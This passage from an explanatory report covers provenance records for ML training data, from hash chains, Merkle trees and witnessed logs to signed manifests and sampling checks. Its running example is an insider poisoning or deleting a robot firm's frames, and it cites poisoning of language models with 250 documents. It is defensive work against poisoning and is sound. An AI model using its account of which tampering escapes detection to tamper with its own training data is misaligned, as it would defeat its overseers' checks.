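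Most of the rest can come from hooks in the training pipeline, pieces of code that write an entry whenever a step runs. Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases and Kubeflow Pipelines already log training runs, settings and results in detail. Spoczynski and colleagues object that these logs are usually unauthenticated, so a reader can't be sure who wrote them. Hooks also don't record anything done outside the pipeline. If an administrator opens a frame in a photo editor and paints out a pedestrian, no pipeline step runs, so no hook writes an entry.

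The operating system is better placed to notice, since every program has to go through it to read or write a file. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, built a tool called CamFlow that records these interactions in Linux. It uses the points in the system's code where Linux already checks whether a program may do what it is asking to do, so existing programs need no changes. The paper measured how much CamFlow slowed several standard workloads when it recorded everything:

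| Workload | Without recording | With recording | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 433 seconds | 442 seconds | 2% |
| Simulated email server | 71 seconds | 79 seconds | 11% |
| Apache web server | 8,235 requests a second | 7,269 | 12% |
| Redis database, costliest operation tested | 1,442,627 operations a second | 1,120,935 | 22% |

Individual requests to the operating system can slow down by a much larger percentage, because most are very short and recording adds a roughly fixed delay. Opening and closing a file took 80% longer, but this added less than a millionth of a second. Doing so for a million separate image files would add less than a second in total, though none of the tests involved training a model.

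The records also take up space. Downloading one web page produced about 12 kilobytes. If handling one frame produced as much, each pass through the robot firm's training set would add about 13 gigabytes. Colleagues of Pasquier's team compressed similar records to 8% of their original size. Users can also tell CamFlow to record only certain files or programs, which cut the overhead for the email server from 11% to 6%. But the record is then incomplete, and an attacker may use the files or programs it leaves out.

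Even a complete system record is coarse. Suppose a script reads 10,000 frames in turn and writes a blurred copy of each. The operating system has no access to the script's internal logic, so its record must list each copy as depending on every frame read up to that point. A hook in the script could record which original each copy came from. Pasquier and colleagues therefore recommend combining system records with records made inside the program, and CamFlow can attach a program's own log entries to the system record.

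None of this covers computers the firm doesn't control. An annotator's laptop at the labelling firm would need its own recording software, and the labelling firm would have to agree to share what it records.

### Designs made for machine learning

Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft adapted a system for authenticating news photos and videos. Their version, VAMP, gives each dataset, piece of training software and model a signed manifest. The manifest contains hashes of the data and of the labels, and pointers to the manifests of the items it was derived from. A fine-tuned detector's manifest would point to those of the original detector and the fine-tuning data. Before training, the developer checks every signature and hash.

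Inserting a manifest into an existing dataset file could break the programs that read it, so VAMP can keep the manifest in a separate file alongside the dataset. Training programs usually take in data in small batches, so VAMP can hash each batch separately. The program can then check the data throughout the run instead of once at the start, which would detect files swapped after the first check.

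*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks* is an ambitious title, since Stokes and colleagues built their system as a web service but report no trial of it against a poisoning attack. They also assume that the operating systems, software tools and manifest database are all secure, so the design does not cover tampering by an administrator who controls the training machine.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends the bill of materials with signatures, versions and links between components. It covers the finished system as well as its training, so a firm can check whether the weights and settings on a robot are the ones it approved. It also links each model to the software used to train and run it. When researchers find a security flaw in a software library, the firm can look up which of its detectors depend on that library.

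Safronov and colleagues report that the AI extensions of SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can list a dataset but don't tie it cryptographically to the model trained on it. Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, are self-reported and include no integrity checks. Safronov and colleagues compared only the tools' features and didn't test how well any of them works in practice.

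The TAIBOM paper acknowledges that the system has no procedure yet for withdrawing trust from everything built on a dataset that later proves to be poisoned. For datasets too large to sign in full, the paper suggests signing a sample, but this would weaken the protection against small attacks. If a firm hashed a random 1% of its frames and an attacker altered two frames, there would be about a 98% chance that neither was in the sample.

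In both designs, a signed record may list dataset version 3 as the input to a training run when the person running the computer actually used something else. Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues developed at Intel, tries to prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine and can prove which program is running. Atlas hashes everything that enters and leaves each step. It then signs the result with a key that the protected hardware generated, so the machine's operator can't simply write a false entry. Each signed entry also contains the hashes of the entries for its inputs, which links the steps into a chain. Outsiders can check that chain without seeing the data, so a carmaker could verify a supplier's work without receiving its recordings.

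Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas while fine-tuning two language-processing models, using hooks in Kubeflow to capture the steps. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of the time needed to write the manifests. They call these results preliminary. The protection is also weakest for training on graphics processors, which they identify as a particular difficulty for current security hardware. A robot firm would need the protection most there, because developers usually train detectors on these processors.

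### Records of data inside a running robot

These designs track data through development, but some of that data is first recorded by a robot in operation. *ADLP* (Yoon and Shao, 2019) presents a logging protocol for the components of a running autonomous system, which often come from different suppliers. After an accident, a supplier has a motive to make its component appear faultless. For example, traffic-sign recognition software might miss a stop sign and then log a picture that doesn't contain one. An investigator who compared its log with the camera's would find two different pictures and couldn't tell which log was false.

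The protocol makes each component commit to what it sent or received:

1. The camera software sends a picture with a serial number and a signed hash of both.
2. The sign recogniser sends back its own signed hash of what it received.
3. Both write log entries that contain both signatures.

If the recogniser doesn't reply, the camera software stops sending it pictures. The recogniser can't later report that it received a different picture, because it would need the camera software's signature on that picture. The serial number stops it from reusing an old signed picture.

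Yoon and Shao prove that the protocol exposes any false or missing entry as long as no two components collude and the log is secure. A dishonest supplier of two components could still design both to hide what they send each other.

Yoon and Shao tested the protocol on a one-tenth-scale self-driving car that followed an indoor track with a camera and a lidar. The car's computer used 77% of its processing capacity without logging, 83% with ordinary logging and 89% with the protocol. The protocol's log files were only about 1% larger than those from ordinary logging. A full-size car produces far more data, and Yoon and Shao say the protocol needs further testing at that scale.

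The protocol could also help with training data. The robot firm registers its frames at the evening upload, so nobody can detect a change made earlier that day. If the firm kept the camera software's signed hashes, it could register each frame moments after capture. Hashing would take little time. The car's small computer hashed a 0.9-megabyte picture in 2.6 milliseconds, and at that speed it could hash 1,048,576 of them in about 46 minutes.

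### What the 2025 guidance recommends

The NSA guidance of May 2025 asks for much of what these designs provide. Besides signed revisions, a new entry for each lasting change, an append-only ledger and a halt to training when verification fails, it recommends several measures for data and models that come from outside:

- Sign a dataset when it arrives.
- Discard any downloaded file whose hash doesn't match the publisher's.
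- Consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no data known to be compromised.
- Use signature methods that could withstand a future quantum computer.

The certificates offer limited assurance, since a supplier can honestly certify a dataset without knowing it has been poisoned. The guidance also exempts temporary changes from the record, such as the mirroring or darkening of frames that training programs often do on the fly without saving the results. A firm that wants to reproduce a training run should therefore record the version and settings of the program that makes these changes.

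The guidance is advice, and a firm that ignores it breaks no law by doing so.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to manage their training, validation and test data properly. This includes attention to where the data came from and how they labelled, cleaned and updated it. Providers must also cover the datasets' provenance in their technical documentation, and keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 15 calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

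Article 12, titled "Record-keeping", requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace how they functioned. Unlike a provenance record, such an operating log wouldn't show who changed a label before training.

None of these articles explicitly requires hashes, signatures or an entry for each item. A provider might satisfy them with a careful written description of its datasets and still be unable to show that someone had deleted 3,000 frames. The Act mostly leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so these duties don't apply directly to self-driving cars.

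Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the amended text for their deadline.

### How common such records are

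Good figures on how many developers keep provenance records are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that detailed, signed records are uncommon. Stokes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people copied training data widely but rarely authenticated it with more than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is no longer secure, because attackers can construct two different files with the same hash. Safronov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mature tools for producing and using software bills of materials were still lacking, and that AI made the problem harder.

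Recording by the operating system has been adopted particularly slowly. Pasquier and colleagues noted in 2017 that none of the earlier tools had been widely adopted. Two of these researchers had worked on such tools and had given up keeping them compatible with new versions of Linux. One tool had required changes to 87 of the system's files, compared with 9 for CamFlow.

Partial records are probably much more common, because anyone who uses an experiment tracker gets a history of training runs without planning for one. That history may show which dataset version was used to train a detector, but it is less likely to show who last changed a label. In interviews by Saeeda and colleagues, people who work on driving data named limited review and logging among their recurring problems.

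## How a record can reveal its own alteration

An administrator who can delete 3,000 frames of people in wheelchairs may also be able to delete the log entries for those frames, so that a check finds nothing wrong. In a survey of provenance systems used for security, Alam and Wang (2021) note that intruders may delete the traces of a successful attack and that the provenance system itself can become a target.

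No cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries, as Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Preventing deletion requires a physical medium, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cryptography can only make the log tamper-evident, so that someone checking it can detect deletions.

### Plain logs and signed entries

A plain log is a file with one line per event, and anyone who can edit the file can change or remove a line. Keeping the log on a separate machine that the firm's data administrators can't reach is a sensible precaution, but whoever runs that machine can still edit the log.

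Signing each entry stops people without the key from changing it undetected. They can still remove it undetected, because the signatures on the other entries remain valid. Numbering the entries would reveal the removal of one from the middle, but not the loss of the last few. The person who holds the key can also renumber and re-sign everything.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) took the laboratory notebook as their model. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, and scientists fill them in order without leaving any blank, so a page is hard to tamper with without leaving signs. Digital files have no binding, so Haber and Stornetta linked the entries with hashes instead.

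### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry gets a value computed from the entry itself and the value before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ e(n))

Here e(n) is the nth entry, H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. This is a chain of four entries, with invented values cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Computed from | Chain value |
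| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Frame 7001 registered | Starting value, entry 1 | 4a1c |
| 2 | Frame 7002 registered | 4a1c, entry 2 | 9e07 |
| 3 | Engineer 5 deleted frame 7001 | 9e07, entry 3 | c35d |
| 4 | Frame 7003 registered | c35d, entry 4 | 18f2 |

An administrator might try to tamper with it in three ways:

- He changes entry 2. Its value no longer comes out as 9e07. If he writes in the new value, entry 3 no longer gives c35d.
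- He removes entry 3 to hide the deletion. Entry 4 now follows entry 2, and joining 9e07 to entry 4 doesn't give 18f2.
- He removes entry 4. The other three entries still give 4a1c, 9e07 and c35d, so every check passes.

He can also repair the chain in the first two cases by recalculating all the later values, which takes a computer a moment. The repaired chain is internally consistent, but it ends in a different value, say 70bb. A hash chain therefore exposes a change in the middle only to someone who knows a genuine later value, such as 18f2.

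In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, clients send the hashes of their documents to a time-stamping service. The service returns a signed certificate that contains details of the previous request, and later tells each client who made the next one. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, check that it refers back to the first, and continue down the chain. The service can't backdate a document to last year, because it has already issued last year's certificates to other people. Haber and Stornetta saw only one way to cheat, which was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

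Having many people sign the chain also makes rewriting harder. In *Data provenance in security and privacy*, Pan, Stakhanova and Ray describe a widely used design by Hasan and colleagues in which everyone who modifies a document signs a checksum covering both the new entry and the previous person's checksum. To rewrite an annotator's entry, the administrator would need the annotator's key and the keys of everyone who signed after her. The design adds little protection if one build script signs every entry.

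### Removing the latest entries

Removing entries from the end of a log, known as truncation, leaves a shorter but still valid chain. To detect it, someone has to know how long the log was before.

One solution is to publish the latest value where nobody can retract it. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety began running a chain of hashes in 1995. The article shows Haber in 2018 pointing out the current value in the New York Times. Surety could not hide a truncation without replacing the old newspapers held in libraries.

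A robot firm could publish one hash every evening that covers the day's log entries. Haber and Stornetta suggested that businesses do something similar by adding the hash of each new document to a daily log and having only the log time-stamped. This would reveal both altered and destroyed documents. But an administrator can still remove the morning's entries at noon, before anyone outside the firm has a hash that covers them.

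Schneier and Kelsey's design ends each finished log with a closing entry. If the closing entry is missing, the checker knows that either someone cut off the end or the machine never finished the log. This works only if an attacker can't write a closing entry, which depends on how the machine handles its keys.

### The Merkle tree

Hash chains are inefficient for looking up individual items. To prove that an old entry belongs to a chain, the owner has to supply everything that came after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. This is the tree for eight frames:

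```
                  root
               /        \
         h1234            h5678
         /   \            /   \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
     h1 h2   h3 h4    h5 h6   h7 h8
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the eight frames. Each value above it is the hash of the two values below it, so h34 is the hash of h3 joined to h4. The value at the top, the root, depends on every frame. If someone alters one pixel of frame 3, then h3, h34, h1234 and the root all change.

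Suppose the labelling firm has a copy of frame 3 and knows the root. The robot firm can prove that frame 3 is in the dataset by sending three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The labelling firm then does the following:

1. It hashes its copy of frame 3 to get h3.
2. It joins h3 to h4 and hashes the result to get h34.
3. It joins h12 to h34 and hashes the result to get h1234.
4. It joins h1234 to h5678, hashes the result, and compares it with the root.

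If the values match, frame 3 is in the dataset. The labelling firm does not need to see the other seven frames. If the robot firm had deleted frame 3 and built a new tree, it could not produce such a proof for the new root.

Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. The robot firm has 1,048,576 (2^20) frames, so a proof takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, compared with many megabytes for the full manifest.

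A proof of inclusion can expose a deleted frame only if someone asks for the proof for that frame. If nobody outside the firm has kept a copy of the frame or its hash, nobody will ask. Comparing the new root with the old one would still show that something had changed, but not which frame was missing.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree for a log that keeps growing. Crosby and Wallach collected four million events from 13 servers in their university department and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes of data with the tree and 800 megabytes with a hash chain.

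Their program added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could have registered the robot firm's whole dataset in about ten minutes. Signing took 83% of the processing time. When other processors did the signing, the estimated rate rose to 10,500 events a second. The tree added 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log. It produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the disk. The computer, hash function and signature method are now outdated, but the tree's advantage in proof size doesn't depend on them.

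### Proving that a log has only grown

A provenance record grows every day, so its root changes too. Someone who kept yesterday's root needs to know whether today's record contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. In the tree above, yesterday's root was h1234. The owner sends one hash, h5678. The checker appends it to yesterday's root, hashes the result and gets today's root. If the owner had changed entry 2 overnight, today's tree would contain a different value in place of h1234, and the checker's result would not match today's root.

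The owner has to send a few more hashes when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree. If yesterday's log had six entries, its root was the hash of h1234 joined to h56. The owner sends h1234, h56 and h78. The checker uses the first two to rebuild yesterday's root, then all three to rebuild today's.

Certificate Transparency relies on these proofs. Browsers use certificates to tell whether they have reached a genuine website, and the system records certificates in public logs so that site owners can spot any they never requested. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. By their formula, a proof that a log has only grown needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a log of 1,048,576 entries.

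With a hash chain, the checker would need every entry added since the last check. Crosby and Wallach's proofs were 1,200 to 2,500 bytes for logs that had grown by anywhere from about two to two million entries.

The proofs can expose tampering only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an owner who knows nobody will ever check a particular root is free to tamper with the entries it covers. Checking a random sample of roots is often enough to catch an owner who tampers repeatedly. If an auditor checks one root in ten and the owner has tampered with 50 roots, the chance of missing all 50 is about 0.5%.

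### Owners who show different logs to different people

Both kinds of proof compare a log with a root that the checker already holds. An owner can defeat them by keeping two logs. Suppose a firm's delivery robot hits a wheelchair user. The firm shows the accident investigator a log recording that it used video frames showing wheelchairs in training, and shows its insurer another recording that it removed those frames for a documented reason. Each log has its own root and passes every check against it. The investigator and the insurer can detect this deception, known as a split view, only if they compare roots.

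Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log could show inconsistent views to different clients. They conclude that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless some other mechanism exposes the inconsistency.

Witnesses are one such mechanism. A witness is an independent party that keeps the latest root it has seen from a log. Each time the log grows, the following happens:

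1. The owner sends the witness the new root and a proof that the new log extends the old one.
2. The witness checks the proof against the root it kept last time.
3. If the proof is correct, the witness signs the new root and keeps it. If not, it refuses.

Readers then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can confirm that a log has only grown, but exposing split views requires several witnesses and a rule that N out of M must sign.

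Any two groups of N witnesses drawn from M must have at least 2N − M members in common. If a log needs signatures from 10 of 15 witnesses, any two groups share at least five. An honest witness never signs two conflicting logs, so the owner would have to corrupt at least five witnesses to get both signed. If only 7 of 15 are needed, two groups may have no members in common, and the owner could get a different log signed by each without corrupting anybody. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source logging project, pointed out that the owner can also show different logs to the person relying on the log and the person monitoring it if they trust entirely different witnesses.

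A robot firm could ask its insurer, its labelling firm and a customer to act as witnesses. They would see only hashes, not pictures, and each would need to keep only one root. But they couldn't tell whether an entry was true, so they would sign a log full of wrong labels as long as nobody had removed or changed an entry.

Witnesses also have to be independent in practice. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 purpose-built devices, called ArmoredWitness, that trusted custodians keep around the world. One team, TrustFabric at Google, operates all of them, so anyone who trusts the network is largely trusting that team. Transparency.dev calls for more independent operators.

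A witness's first signature proves little, because the witness has no earlier root to compare with. According to another Sigsum message, a signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. Owners can also hide recent entries by giving readers an old root with genuine signatures. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda recommends checking the time on the witnesses' signatures. This catches an outdated root, so it also helps against truncation.

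In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed spreading trust among many people. In their second scheme, a document's hash determines which clients must sign and date it, so the author can't choose signers who would collude. If half of all clients were dishonest and 40 had to sign, a dishonest author would have to try about a trillion versions of the document before finding one whose hash selected only dishonest clients.

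The best working example for data files is probably the Go Checksum Database, which Google runs for the programming language Go. It logs the name, version and hash of every software package that passes through Google's download service. According to Valsorda, the standard download command checks a proof of inclusion for each package, so programmers are protected without managing keys. A dataset publisher could log each release in the same way. An internet draft by Mih (2026) works towards a more general format by defining logs and witnesses for signed records of any kind.

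### Stolen keys

If a thief copies an annotator's signing key in June, he can sign false labels in her name. He can also backdate them to May, when only she had the key, and the signatures alone would not reveal the forgery.

If a thief uses an annotator's stolen key to sign a label backdated to May, the label's position in a witnessed log will reveal the false date. Witnesses have already signed the log's roots for May, so the thief can add the label only after the latest entry, in June. Haber and Stornetta note that their chain fixes the order of documents without relying on signatures. Once the firm discovers the theft and works out that it happened in June, it can distrust everything logged under that key since then and keep the annotator's earlier work.

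Replacing keys regularly limits the damage further. Schneier and Kelsey took this idea as far as it goes by giving every entry its own key. They described the method in their conference paper and again in a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A(0). For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

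1. It writes the entry and calculates the new chain value.
2. It uses the current key, A(n), to compute an authentication code for the chain value. The code works like a signature, except that checking it requires the same secret key.
3. It hashes A(n) to get the next key, A(n+1), and destroys A(n).

Suppose an attacker takes over the machine after entry 500. He finds only the key for entry 501, and he can't run the hash function backwards to get the earlier ones. He can delete entries 480 to 500, but he can't write a convincing replacement for entry 480 without key 480, which no longer exists on the machine. He can't add an early closing entry for the same reason. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from A(0), so it discovers the deletion when it next receives the log.

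The method can't protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. It also assumes that no copies of the old keys survive. If an automatic backup copied key 300 to another disk, anyone who finds the copy can calculate all the later keys. The trusted machine could also forge the entire log, because it holds the first key.

Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that several logging machines record one another's latest chain values, so that an attacker who wanted to rewrite one log would have to rewrite the others as well. The robot firm could do this with little overhead by having its upload server, labelling system and training cluster exchange values every few minutes.

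### Trusted hardware

A firm can rely on tamper-resistant hardware instead of auditors. Atlas, the Intel design, signs entries inside a protected part of the processor. Hardware can also hold a signing key so that nobody can copy it, though an intruder who controls the computer may still be able to make the hardware sign false entries.

Crosby and Wallach argue that such systems are only as secure as their hardware, which must withstand an attacker with full physical access. They consider their own assumptions simpler, because the log's owner has to prove that it is behaving correctly whatever machine it uses. They still suggest that trusted hardware could serve as an auditor. The ArmoredWitness devices come close to this, since their designs are open and users can verify the software that runs on them.

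Schneier and Kelsey's example of an electronic wallet suggests how the two approaches can work together. The wallet's tamper resistance keeps most attackers out but is not perfect, so its log should survive a break-in and allow the bank to detect it. A delivery robot is similarly exposed because it operates on the pavement, where anyone can pick it up.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers maintain together, with rules for agreeing on the next entries. The idea draws heavily on the work of Haber and Stornetta, whose papers the original Bitcoin paper cites. Pan and colleagues treat blockchain-based provenance as a separate category.

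With a public blockchain, unlike a log with witnesses, no single owner can refuse to add an entry, and users don't have to agree on a list of witnesses. Both features matter when the participants don't know or trust one another. They matter less to a robot firm, which already decides what goes into its own record and can name an insurer and a few customers as witnesses. To use a public blockchain, the firm would have to pay fees and wait for its entries to be accepted, and it couldn't take the record down afterwards.

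Many companies would use a private blockchain instead. A firm that runs all the computers itself can rewrite the chain just as it could an ordinary log. If its partners run some of them, those partners are in effect witnesses.

A public blockchain can still be useful as a noticeboard. The firm keeps an ordinary log and posts its root there once a day, much as Surety uses the newspaper.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

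Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both made the discovery during tests of models they had not yet released. The flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods, so patching one program won't remove them. The companies did not name any algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer US methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

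The announcement doesn't show whether anyone can now forge the signatures on provenance records, and a firm that uses an older signature method can't tell whether it is affected.

Hash functions may well be unaffected. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA, is built almost entirely from hash functions such as SHA-256, and a serious general weakness in SHA-256 would probably have affected it. This is only indirect evidence, because SLH-DSA doesn't depend on every property that a provenance record needs. It could remain secure even if someone found a way to make two files with the same hash, but an insider could use that method to register a harmless frame and later swap in a poisoned one.

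If the findings cover a signature method in common use, records that depend on signatures alone would be most vulnerable. A forger could produce a manifest with last year's date and the right engineer's signature. A witnessed log would be harder to forge because its order depends on hashes. The witnesses' signatures might be forgeable too, but a reader could still compare the log with a root that a witness had stored or a newspaper had printed.

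Haber and Stornetta pointed out that breaking the method behind a time-stamp casts doubt on all earlier time-stamps, whereas breaking the method behind a payment system leaves past payments standing. Their remedy was to renew the old time-stamps. If the firm signs its existing log with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one, it has evidence that the old signatures existed when only the real key holders could have made them, which it would not have if it renewed them after the break.

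Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others also signed, supports the US government's call for everyone to speed up the change. In 2025, the NSA's data guidance had already recommended post-quantum methods for signatures.

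Not every method designed to resist quantum computers is safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens the HAWK signature scheme. No production system was affected. Still, a firm would do well to choose a finished NIST standard and to record which method it used for each signature, so that it can find and renew the signatures later.

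### Erasing personal data from a log that keeps everything

A passer-by may have a legal right to make the robot firm erase its pictures of her, but the firm's log is worthless as evidence if entries can disappear. The log also holds personal data about the firm's workers, such as who labelled each frame and when.

The simplest solution is to keep personal data out of the log. The log holds only the hash of each frame, and the firm keeps the frame in ordinary storage, where it can be deleted. Deleting the frame leaves the chain and the tree intact because they depend only on the hash. Similarly, the log can identify a staff member as annotator 88, while a separate table that the firm can edit links that number to a name.

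Hashing doesn't always hide the original. A street photograph has too many possible versions for anyone to guess, but someone who already has a copy can hash it and confirm that the firm once held it. Short pieces of data, such as email addresses, are much easier to guess. If the log contained hashes of email addresses, anyone could hash a long list of addresses and look for matches, which is why Valsorda rejected plain hashes for his own service.

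A salt prevents people from checking guesses about the data against its hash. It is a random value, different for each item, that the firm joins to the data before hashing and keeps secret, outside the log. With a salt of 128 random bits, a guesser would have to try 2^128 combinations for every address, which no computer can do. When somebody asks for erasure, the firm deletes both the data and the salt, and nobody can then use the remaining hash to confirm a guess.

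Valsorda used a related tool called a verifiable random function. It works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. When a user asks for deletion, his service can't remove the log entries, but it can stop revealing which ones belong to that user.

Some personal details have to go into the log itself, such as when the written reason for a correction mentions someone. The firm can encrypt each person's details under a separate key and destroy that key on request. The encrypted text stays in the log and in every backup, but nobody can read it. This is often easier than finding every copy of a file. It fails if somebody has copied the key or later breaks the encryption.

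Crosby and Wallach designed a log that lets its owner delete whole entries and prove that only permitted ones were removed. Whoever adds an entry marks it if the owner must keep it. The log is stored as a tree, and the marks carry upwards, so the value at the top of each branch shows whether the branch contains any marked entries. The owner can replace an unmarked branch with its top value, and an auditor can then confirm that every missing branch was unmarked. In one test, 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree were removed. The design suits routine clearing of old records better than individual deletion requests, because the owner has to set the marking rules when the log begins. Auditors also have to finish some checks before the deletion, since the owner can't produce proofs for the removed part afterwards.

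### Whether a remaining hash is personal data

European regulators have mostly treated hashing as pseudonymisation, which means that the hash replaces the original but still counts as personal data because someone may be able to link it back to a person. The EU's data-protection authorities took this position in a joint opinion in 2014. But in 2019, Spain's regulator and the EU's own data-protection supervisor accepted that a hash could count as anonymous if an analysis showed that nobody was reasonably likely to re-identify the person.

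France's regulator, CNIL, addressed permanent logs in its 2018 guidance on blockchains. It suggested that deleting the original data and the secret key used for a keyed hash comes close to the effect of erasure, but it didn't declare the two legally equivalent. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because that depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the person.

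The hash of a frame is therefore likely to be personal data for the robot firm as long as the firm has the frame, the salt or a table linking the hash to a person. Once the firm has destroyed all three, it has a good argument that the hash is no longer personal data. The argument is weaker if the hash is unsalted and other people still have copies of the frame. A firm that wants to rely on this argument should salt its hashes from the start, because it can't add a salt to an entry that witnesses have already covered.

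### Recording the erasure

Once the frames are gone, the firm needs an entry that explains their absence. For the passer-by who appeared in four frames, it might contain:

- the log positions of the four frames
- the date, and the engineer who deleted them
- the authority, which is erasure request 212 and the name of the rule that applies
- the scope, including whether the deletion covered backups
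- the signatures of the engineer and of a second person who approved the request

The entry refers to the request by number to keep the passer-by's name out of the permanent log. The firm keeps the request elsewhere for as long as the law allows. The next manifest should list 1,048,572 frames, and a checker can match the four missing frames to this entry.

Without the second signature, a dishonest engineer could delete 3,000 frames of wheelchair users and log each deletion under an invented erasure request, and the hashes, proofs and witnesses would all show that the record was intact.

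## What provenance checks detect and what they miss

Comparing a dataset with its provenance record is simple and finds most changes and deletions made after registration. It can't show that the data was sound when the firm registered it.

### The manifest check

Before a training run, an engineer at the robot firm would do the following:

1. Check the signature on the manifest, so that she doesn't compare the frames with a forged list.
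2. Recompute the hash of every file in the folder.
3. Compare the names and hashes with those in the manifest.
4. Sort the differences into changed files (same name, different hash), missing files (in the manifest but not the folder) and unexpected files (in the folder but not the manifest).
5. Look in the log for an entry that explains each difference.

Suppose the folder holds 1,048,574 frames instead of 1,048,576. Three frames are missing, and one file is unexpected. The unexpected file has the same hash as one of the missing frames, so somebody only renamed that frame. The log shows that the firm deleted another at a passer-by's request. The third is unexplained, so the engineer has to find out what happened to it.

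The same check works for label files and test data. Even a small computer can hash a million frames in under an hour.

### What the check finds in eight cases

| What happens | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone changes a frame after registration | Found | The hash no longer matches the manifest |
| Someone deletes a frame after registration | Found | The manifest lists a frame that the folder lacks |
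| Someone poisons a frame before registration | Missed | The firm hashed the poisoned version, so later checks match |
| An authorised insider enters a false label | Change recorded, harm missed | She signed and logged the new version, so its hash matches |
| Someone alters a frame outside the captured steps | Found, but without a culprit | The hash doesn't match, and no entry shows who did it |
| Someone cuts off the end of the log | Found only with an outside copy | The shorter log is valid, and only a later root exposes it |
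| The key holder rewrites the history | Found only with an outside copy | The new hashes and signatures all agree with one another |
| Nobody ever collected the data | Missed | There was never a file or an entry |

The fifth verdict holds only if the alteration changes a stored file. Someone could tamper with the program that feeds frames to the detector, so that it blanks out wheelchairs as it reads each frame. The stored files would stay the same, and every hash would match. The firm would also have to hash its training code to detect this.

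If the firm builds a new manifest while an altered frame is still in the folder, later checks will pass, and only the frame's own history will reveal the change.

### Checking only a sample

A firm with far more data might check only some of it. If k frames out of N are changed or missing and an engineer checks n manifest entries at random, her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

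C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n entries from N. The approximation on the right treats each affected frame as having an n/N chance of being in the sample. For the robot firm's 1,048,576 frames, it gives these results:

| Affected frames | 1,000 entries checked | 10,000 entries checked | All entries checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 250 | 21% | 91% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 94% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

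Two deletions were enough to change the robot's decision in the simple voting example, and 250 poisoned documents worked on every language model Souly and colleagues tested. A sample of 10,000 entries would probably expose an attack that affected 250 entries but would almost certainly miss the two deletions. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two affected frames, the engineer would have to check about 814,000 entries, so she might as well check every entry.

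She also has to draw the sample from the manifest. If she picks 10,000 files from the folder and looks them up in the manifest, they can all match no matter how many frames are missing, because she can't pick a file that is no longer there. Sampling the folder is useful only for finding changed or unexpected files.

Nobody should be able to predict the sample. An administrator who knows which entries she will check can leave those frames alone.

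### Harmless mismatches

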